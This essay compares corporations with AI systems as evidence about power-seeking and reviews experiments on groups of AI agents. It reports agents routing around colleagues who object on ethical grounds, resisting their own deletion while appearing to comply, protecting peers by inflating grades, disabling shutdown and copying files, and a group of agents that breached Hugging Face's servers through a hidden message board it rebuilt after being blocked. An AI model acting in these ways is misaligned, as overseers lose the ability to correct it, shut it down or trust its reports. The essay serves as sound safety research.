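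Yudkowsky gives a longer list of differences in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Corporations greatly outperform individuals at work that many people can do in parallel, so Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But on work that can't be divided, a company is about as good as its best employee. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat an internet team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like a board game than like aircraft design, and that companies often act less intelligently than their chief executives would.

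Corporations also show convergent behavior only some of the time. Some fight hard to survive, while others have executives who are lazy even when facing competition. Employees will not go to any length to save the company, partly because they would bear the risks while others got most of the benefits. For example, if managers had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders might gain, but the managers could go to prison.

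Companies put little effort into thinking better. Few have set up internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, and Yudkowsky suspects this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers. A company cannot redesign its employees' brains, and it has no basic speed advantage over them, because hiring more people does not make any of them think faster. It also faces governments and rival companies whose people are just as clever.

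Yudkowsky contrasts corporations with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could improve its own algorithms, run as one very large mind, and add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It might act faster than people could react, or invent technology that let it ignore its rivals. It would also be willing to kill everyone, whereas even a tobacco company's staff would balk at a plan to kill everyone, themselves included.

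The argument from organizations is meant to work without assuming a unified agent, but the paperclip maximizer is such an agent, because it has a single goal and its copies never disagree. If corporations are relatively harmless partly because their members want different things, then unity affects how far power-seeking goes, even if some power-seeking can occur without it.

### The price of adding conditions

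Grace anticipated such answers, including that corporations may not have destroyed the world because they consist of people who can rein them in, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. She replies that the original argument must then mention these conditions, so that it applies to AI systems but not to corporations.

She is right, and adding the conditions makes the argument harder to establish. Its proponents must show that AI systems will not only be smarter than people and have bad goals, but also, for example, be much faster or able to multiply without the coordination problems of a large company. Jenner and Treutlein's version already includes a capability condition, since it concerns systems that could overpower humanity rather than systems slightly smarter than one person. But that condition comes close to assuming the conclusion unless there is separate evidence that such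 systems are coming.

How much the differences between corporations and future AI systems affect the argument depends on whether a takeover requires all of them or only some. Suppose there are four relevant differences, and each has a 70 percent chance of appearing, independently of the others. If a takeover requires all four, the chance that AI systems will meet that requirement is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24 percent. If any one is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or about 99 percent. Much of the disagreement between Grace and her critics is about which case is closer to the truth. The differences are probably not independent, though, because AI systems that can do research quickly might soon produce the others.

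### How good a team's best idea can be

Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, quality superintelligence thinks better, and collective superintelligence combines many minds. AISafety.info, an introductory website, describes corporations as closest to the collective kind. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simple model to show that a company gains little by adding people when it needs one good idea.

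In this model, every member of a team suggests an idea, and the team keeps the best one. Idea quality is normally distributed around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. If the *n* members' ideas are independent, the expected quality of the best one is

100 + 20 × *E*(*n*)

Here *E*(*n*) is the average of the highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The middle column of the table gives the results:

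| People | Team always identifies its best idea | Manager's scores have a 0.5 correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 106 |
| 10 | 131 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 132 |
| 10,000 | 177 | 139 |

The first 100 people raise the expected quality by 50 points, but the next 900 add only 15, bringing it to 165. All eight billion people on Earth would reach about 228. One person would have an idea worth 165 only about once in 1,700 attempts, so a team of 1,000 is still a large improvement. But the team will never have an idea that no human could have. A single copy of an AI system whose ideas averaged 165 would match the whole team.

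The team must also recognize its best idea. Judging is often easier than inventing, as when anyone can see that a rocket has exploded. But predicting the explosion from the blueprints takes almost as much skill as designing a rocket that won't explode. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator took for a mistake, but the move helped it win. A company of human Go players would probably have rejected that move even if someone had suggested it.

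In the right-hand column, a manager scores every idea and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores correlate with true quality at *r*, the expected quality of the chosen idea is 100 + 20 × *r* × *E*(*n*). With a correlation of 0.5, a team of 1,000 does about as well as 12 people with a perfect judge. To bring the expected quality back to 165 by hiring, the manager would need more people than there are on Earth.

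Colleagues have often had similar training and attended the same meetings, so their ideas are not independent either. If the correlation between any two members' ideas is 0.75, the figures in the right-hand column apply even when the manager's judgment is perfect.

This could be a serious limit for teams of AI agents that all run on one model. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. In some teams that number keeps rising as the team grows, but in others it reaches a limit that adding more agents doesn't raise.

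### Copying and speed

Some of the differences on Yudkowsky's list have begun to appear. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

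A company would struggle to hire 10,000 first-rate mathematicians at any price. OpenAI launched its agents only four days after the date it gives for the start of the model's training. When a further-trained version became available during the project, OpenAI moved the agents to it, an upgrade no employer can make to its employees' brains.

AI systems can already be copied, but copying gives them power only if they use the extra labor for their own ends, and OpenAI's agents were working on a problem people had given them. Grace argues that the total amount of capability matters. AI systems that were together slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. Only the effort they put into seizing power would count, however.

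AI systems also have an advantage in speed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on software tasks that they complete successfully. They write code quickly, take fewer steps and need to look up less. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that one model produced about 91 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or roughly 4,000 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute. At that speed, the model would take about 25 minutes to produce the roughly 139,000 tokens it used per task.

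Faster thinking does not shorten the time spent waiting for other things. If a project takes 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for laboratory tests and permits, an AI team that thinks ten times as fast will finish in 46 days instead of 100. The claim that an AI system could act before any government had time to respond is still a prediction, but speed may already be a large advantage in work done entirely on computers, such as hacking.

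### Communication and shared goals

AI agents that work together still have some of the problems that people in an office have. In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because everyone has more colleagues to talk to. Nine people can form 36 pairs, and 10,000 can form almost 50 million.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested teams of up to nine AI agents and found that communication overhead grew faster than the team. Agents, like people, normally have to put their reasoning into words for others to read. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that when every agent in a team ran on the same model, performance often rose at first and then fell as the team grew. Llama 3.1, an older model, was about 27 percent less accurate at logical reasoning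 with eight agents than with one. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found diminishing returns, but suggests that a more structured team can limit coordination overhead.

OpenAI's project shows that these problems do not rule out very large teams. Its agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. That is about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents evidently did most of their work without consulting one another. OpenAI divided them into groups, much as a large company divides work among departments. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights and pass them on.

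The task also avoided the problem of recognizing the best idea, because a computer can check a formal proof. Checking this one took another 17 hours. Many other tasks can't be checked this way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of what AI models can do. The update included tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Setting a company's strategy is more like these tasks than like proving a theorem, so 10,000 agents might be much less impressive at running a company than at mathematics.

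People also made important decisions in the project. They chose the problems, and they moved agents from other work to Navier–Stokes after the agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without friction. Other teams of agents have run with less supervision. Goldman (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor had left a swarm of agents alone for a week to build a web browser. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works".

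Future agents may communicate much better than people can. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that AI workers will exchange internal representations without turning them into words, and that a central AI manager will create specialized copies of itself and later absorb what they have learned. It also predicts that a company staffed by such copies will have no employees who put their own interests first. In that case, the promotions that drive growth in Jensen's theory would no longer matter. But the conflict between managers and shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know nearly everything about the company while its owners would know very little. The essay gives this general picture only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

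Present agents already share a model, but they do not necessarily share a goal. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations always behave well, and other groups running the same model to prove that the equations can break down. Copies might still share aims that their instructions do not mention, and those aims could unite them against the people in charge. Copies might also behave worse in a group than alone, a possibility researchers have begun to test.

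### Whether AI systems can redesign themselves

Yudkowsky's comparison relies heavily on self-improvement, which would let an AI system escape the limits on a company's intelligence. AI systems already help to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much they speed up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

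Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

Faster research also does not show that self-improvement will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then continue to speed up until it produces superintelligence. The doubling in speed is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already prevents extra AI labor from helping much, though it could do so later.

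The outcome depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If one improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit within 24 months. If each takes 90 percent as long, the limit is ten years. If each takes longer than the last because the remaining problems are harder, progress will slow. The leading company's advantage over its rivals also depends on this. A two-month lead equals two months of progress at today's pace, but if research became ten times as fast, the same lead would equal twenty months of progress at today's pace.

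So far, AI systems have improved their successors inside companies, where people choose what to build and when to release it. The corporations that develop AI are therefore gaining the abilities that Yudkowsky said corporations lacked. They can copy skilled labor, speed up much of their work and improve the minds that do it. Their managers and shareholders are still human, but the fact that companies with only human workers have not taken over is weaker evidence about what these companies could do.

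## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have tested whether copies of one model behave worse as a team than alone by comparing the work of groups of AI agents with that of a single agent. Most of these experiments measure whether a group's output is harmful or skewed. Few test whether agents acquire resources or resist shutdown, and those that do mostly study agents acting for themselves or for one other agent, rather than a group acting as a whole.

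### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They define an AI organization as a group of AI agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal. They gave the same 12 tasks to such organizations and to a single agent running the same model.

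Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and one agent wrote the final proposal for the client. Each task drew on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company, so each offered a profitable way to do something wrong. In one, a regional bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims that it had done this by discriminating against minority borrowers. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to imagine a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

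Another AI model scored the proposals from 1 to 7. The business score covered six qualities, such as innovation and cost savings. The ethics score covered eight, such as non-discrimination and personal freedom. The researchers adapted these eight from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, so a high ethics score means only that a proposal follows Anthropic's published rules.

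The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and coding agents approved one another's code. The researchers scored these tasks by running the finished programs:

- **News.** The program picks 50 articles that will attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tend to attract more. The ethics score falls as the share of false stories rises.
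- **Intensive care.** The program decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, and the ethics score falls with each case the program misses.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy tasks, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, almost half the scale's range. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the single agent still scored 2.27 points higher.

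In Shen and colleagues' loan task, the single agent declined to target the bank's most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programs instead. The organization proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It added a compliance plan designed to attract as little attention from regulators as possible. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent's scores were 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the organization's were 0.8 and 0.35.

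An AI judge might prefer cautious wording, so the researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which kind of system had written each one. The crowdworkers, who were not experts in ethics, judged what would happen if somebody carried out the proposal. They gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the organizations 0.38, while the AI judge gave 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was smaller in the crowdworkers' ratings, but in the same direction.

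### Why the organizations did worse

Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the transcripts, one of which was the division of labor. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents who only searched the web or projected revenue did their part without considering its purpose. Managers who split up a task tended to pass on only the limits written into the instructions, and so left out the ethical ones. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined an AI predictor with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters. Teams relied on AI predictors in 37 of 50 runs, almost always without such safeguards.

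The other cause was that agents worked around colleagues who objected. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. The problem was milder in the software teams. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

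Xu Qinxian's superiors got around his refusal at Tiananmen in much the same way. The workaround is more surprising here because every agent was running the same model. Suppose a model refuses a certain task 60 percent of the time. If eight copies decide independently, all eight will refuse in only 0.6<sup>8</sup>, or about 2 percent, of cases, and the willing copies can carry on in the rest. This weakens the hope that conspirators could not replace an AI that refuses with a more willing copy. Preventing this would require a model that refuses very reliably. If each copy refused 99.9 percent of the time, all eight would refuse about 99 percent of the time.

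The experiment also counts against part of Heylighen's argument. Heylighen expected competing values to restrain an agent, and they did restrain the single agent, which had to consider profit and ethics together. Dividing the same considerations among several agents removed much of that restraint, so a lack of unity can make a system more extreme. But the experiment did not test for power-seeking, because the client had assigned the goal and the organizations could not gain money or authority for themselves through the tasks.

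### How far the result extends

The gap depended heavily on the model. When the researchers repeated the tasks with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows how far the organizations fell below single agents on ethics, on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News | 0.14 | 0.14 |
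| Intensive care | 0.15 | 0.01 |

In the news task, the newer model improved single agents and organizations by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Claude Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, which made its organizations ineffective.

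The shape of the organization mattered little. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and flat, hierarchical or other structures. The proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a clearer effect.

The researchers claim only that in some realistic situations, a model follows its developer's rules when working alone but not as part of an organization. They don't claim that every model behaves this way, and they allow that some organizations might behave better than single agents. All five models are now old, and Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1, so current models may not have the same problem.

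### A company that lost the cause of a failure

Rohit Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a different kind of failure in a simulated company. Five agents ran a field service business, one each for operations, finance, customer relations, engineering, and risk. After an outage at an important customer, a medical company, the agents had to work out what had happened and keep the official records up to date.

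Part of the cause was a decision to hold back an approval. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" and didn't mention the decision. The engineering agent relied on that note and wrote an account that also omitted the decision, and the operations agent used that account to update the work order. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of the true cause, but none of them corrected the record. The outage clock was left stopped in the billing system, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and a review.

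The false record favored the company at the customer's expense, yet no agent seems to have intended this. Each described the cause in terms that suited its own job, and the next agent received the shortened version. A single agent that went through the same events kept the record accurate.

Krishnan had to search for a situation in which a group of honest agents produced a false record. When the test looked like an invitation to lie, the agents were careful. When they could all see one shared document, they acted like a group editing a single note, and the problem did not arise. His simulation is therefore good evidence that the problem can occur, but it is little guide to how often it does. It also suggests a simple remedy: letting all the agents see the same evidence in one place.

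### Group size and conformity

Groups can also develop preferences that their members lack. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a game in which each agent chooses one of two words. Both gain points if their words match and lose points if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five rounds. Nobody asks the whole group to agree, but the group nearly always ends up using a single word.

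The researchers tried 11 pairs of words with four models. Sometimes the group exaggerated a preference that its members already had, and sometimes it acquired one that they lacked. In a few cases the group reversed its members' preference. For example, a single agent running Meta's Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. The researchers could not run groups that large, so they simulated them using each model's probabilities of choosing each word.

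Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, by which they mean a mismatch between the group and its members, not a conflict with human values. Their finding is relevant to the objection that organizations are ambitious only because their members are. If the agents had been choosing whether to ask for more computing power, their individual preferences might not have predicted the group's choice. However, a reversal could just as easily make a group of ambitious agents modest.

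De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied what happens when agents can see everyone else's opinion. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on subjects from immigration to cats and dogs. In their main experiments, a group had 50 agents. At each step one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support, with no memory of its earlier choices. A single formula described nearly all the models:

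*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here *P* is the probability that the agent chooses the first opinion, and *m* is the group's balance of opinion, which runs from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. β is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's leaning toward the first opinion. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion about 60 percent of the time, so the group tends to move that way. But if 45 of the 50 agents start with the second opinion, *m* is −0.8 and the probability falls to 6 percent. That is less than the 10 percent who hold the first opinion, so the group moves further from what its members would otherwise prefer. With a stronger leaning of 0.4, the probability would be 17 percent, and the group would gradually return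 to the first opinion. For this value of β, the group returns only if the leaning is above about 0.27.

Groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B could become trapped in this way on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 percent for a Gemini model and 30 percent for a ChatGPT model. Temporary pressure can be enough to trap a group. In one test, researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, and the 50 kept the new opinion after the 35 had gone. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

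A trapped group keeps its position even though no agent remembers how the group reached it or tries to defend it. This is persistence rather than resistance, in the terms used earlier for government agencies. The experiment may also exaggerate conformity, because the agents saw only a list of what others thought, without arguments or evidence. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that well-behaved agents do not guarantee a safe group. That is plausible, but most of their opinion pairs concern matters on which people legitimately disagree, so a group that changes sides has not necessarily become dangerous.

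### Random errors and systematic ones

Some critics doubt that even a single AI model is coherent enough to pursue power. Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey relied on people's impressions of coherence, but Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, measured it from models' mistakes. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average:

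Error = bias² + variance

Incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10. One model outputs 14 every time, while another outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16. The first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second model's answers average 10, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues compare the first kind of failure to the pursuit of a wrong goal and the second to an industrial accident. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the formula.

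Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of their error. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

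The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became slightly less consistent or did not change. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned the correct goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

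*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on GreaterWrong, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the ability to pursue goals. A model that rarely makes mistakes could still have an incoherence close to 1 if those mistakes were random. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word for whether errors are consistent from one attempt to the next, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence.

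Instrumental convergence is another reason for caution. Suppose a model pursued a different wrong goal in each of 30 attempts. Its final results would vary widely, so it would be rated incoherent on this measure. But if money helped with all 30 goals, the model might try to get money every time. A test for power-seeking would have to cover the steps that the attempts have in common as well as their results.

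Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several answers reduces variance. If a model's squared bias is 4 and its variance is 12, its incoherence is 75 percent. Averaging 12 independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and the incoherence to 20 percent, but leaves the bias unchanged. An organization that pooled its agents' judgments could therefore be more consistent than any of its members, including in its mistakes. This works less well for actions, because an organization usually can't repeat an action and average the results.

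### Tests of resource acquisition and self-preservation

In the experiments that come closest to testing for power-seeking, agents live in a simulated world and need resources to survive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy. The instructions explained the rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

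In the harshest test, two agents had little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in five of six trials (83 percent) and two Gemini models did so in half, while two Claude models and three other OpenAI models never attacked. When the instructions called the situation a game, GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials (17 percent). With so few trials, these rates are rough estimates. Because one word changed GPT-4o's behavior this much, its attacks may depend more on the kind of story it recognizes than on a settled wish to survive.

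Not all the agents tried to get as much as they could. Once energy was plentiful, those running GPT-4.1-mini stopped moving around, while those running GPT-4o kept exploring.

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a community of 25 agents who worked in three factories and could give each other resources, attack or merge. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken values such as benevolence, tradition and power. They then had another AI model search the logs for seven kinds of behavior, including power-seeking and self-preservation, and it found both. Agents whose prompts emphasized power betrayed and deceived others more often. Communities in which nobody valued benevolence tended to collapse.

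Scarcity was built into this world. Under the formula for factory output, 25 agents spread evenly over the three factories would produce about 17 units a day, but they need about 25 to stay alive. Zhang and colleagues describe the community as a stress test and warn that they measured patterns of behavior, not the agents' intentions. Because the prompts supplied the values, the experiment also provides little evidence about what agents would want without those prompts.

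In *The Energy Society* (2026), each agent has a budget of tokens, uses some of it whenever it writes, and stops operating when the budget runs out. When agents competed, some gave others self-serving recommendations. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a simulation in which some agents have more control over a shared resource than others, which is a way to study how agents use power they have been given.

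In all these simulated worlds, agents compete with one another. The agents are more like Jensen's managers or Tilly's lords than like a company or a state, so the simulations don't test whether a group can seek power that its members would not seek for themselves.

Shutdown experiments usually involve one agent. *SurvAIval* (2026) gave each of 15 agents from six developers a decision about itself to carry out, such as its own deletion. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26 percent of cases and blocked it in 70 percent of those, or about 18 percent of all cases. In 43 percent of the cases of self-preservation, the agent hid it by appearing to comply in the conversation when it had not taken the step it promised or claimed.

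Agents also protect one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that could lead to another agent's shutdown, such as grading its work. Nobody told the models to protect the other agent, but all eight sometimes did, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown process or copying the agent's files to safety. They also protected themselves more when another agent was present. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the behavior again, though some of the rates were quite different. Models protected a human employee from being fired about as much as they protected an AI agent from shutdown, so loyalty among AI systems probably doesn't explain the behavior.

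Mutual protection could still make a group of agents hard to shut down. If each agent shielded the agent it worked with, the group might survive even if no agent cared about the group itself, much as USAID's defenders each had their own reason to save it. But Potter and colleagues tested only the protection of individual agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and notes that neither tested resource acquisition or long-term efforts to prevent a shutdown.

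None of these experiments directly tests for power-seeking by a divided group. A direct test would give the members of an AI organization conflicting goals and a chance to gain computing power or money that their task did not require. It would show such power-seeking if the members agreed to take these resources more often than single agents did.

### Agents that organized themselves

The strongest evidence comes from an organization that nobody had planned, formed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack through an unauthorized message board. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for the investigation.

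According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another on the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When the agent that had created the board began to run out of computing budget, it handed its work to a successor with more. The successor assigned jobs to the others, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already stopped the agents from posting messages after a security incident on July 4. The agents found another way to communicate and set up a new board.

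This group had a hierarchy, survived a change of leader and re-formed after an attempt to stop it. Its members' self-interest does not fully explain what it did. The agents were trying to beat a test, but some risked their own chance of success to help the rest. Agents that had already seen forbidden answers, or were near the end of their runs, took on experiments that could ruin their own results. Clive and his colleagues in Bengal, by contrast, put their own gain ahead of the East India Company's interests.

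But the agents all seem to have wanted to beat the same test, and a shared goal is the kind of unity that matters most to critics of instrumental convergence. They are more like Bostrom's functional soup, which has many parts and one lasting aim, than like an organization whose members want different things. They also had an ordinary reason to rebuild the message board, because they had not yet beaten the test. Michels's party officials, by contrast, came to protect their organization for its own sake.
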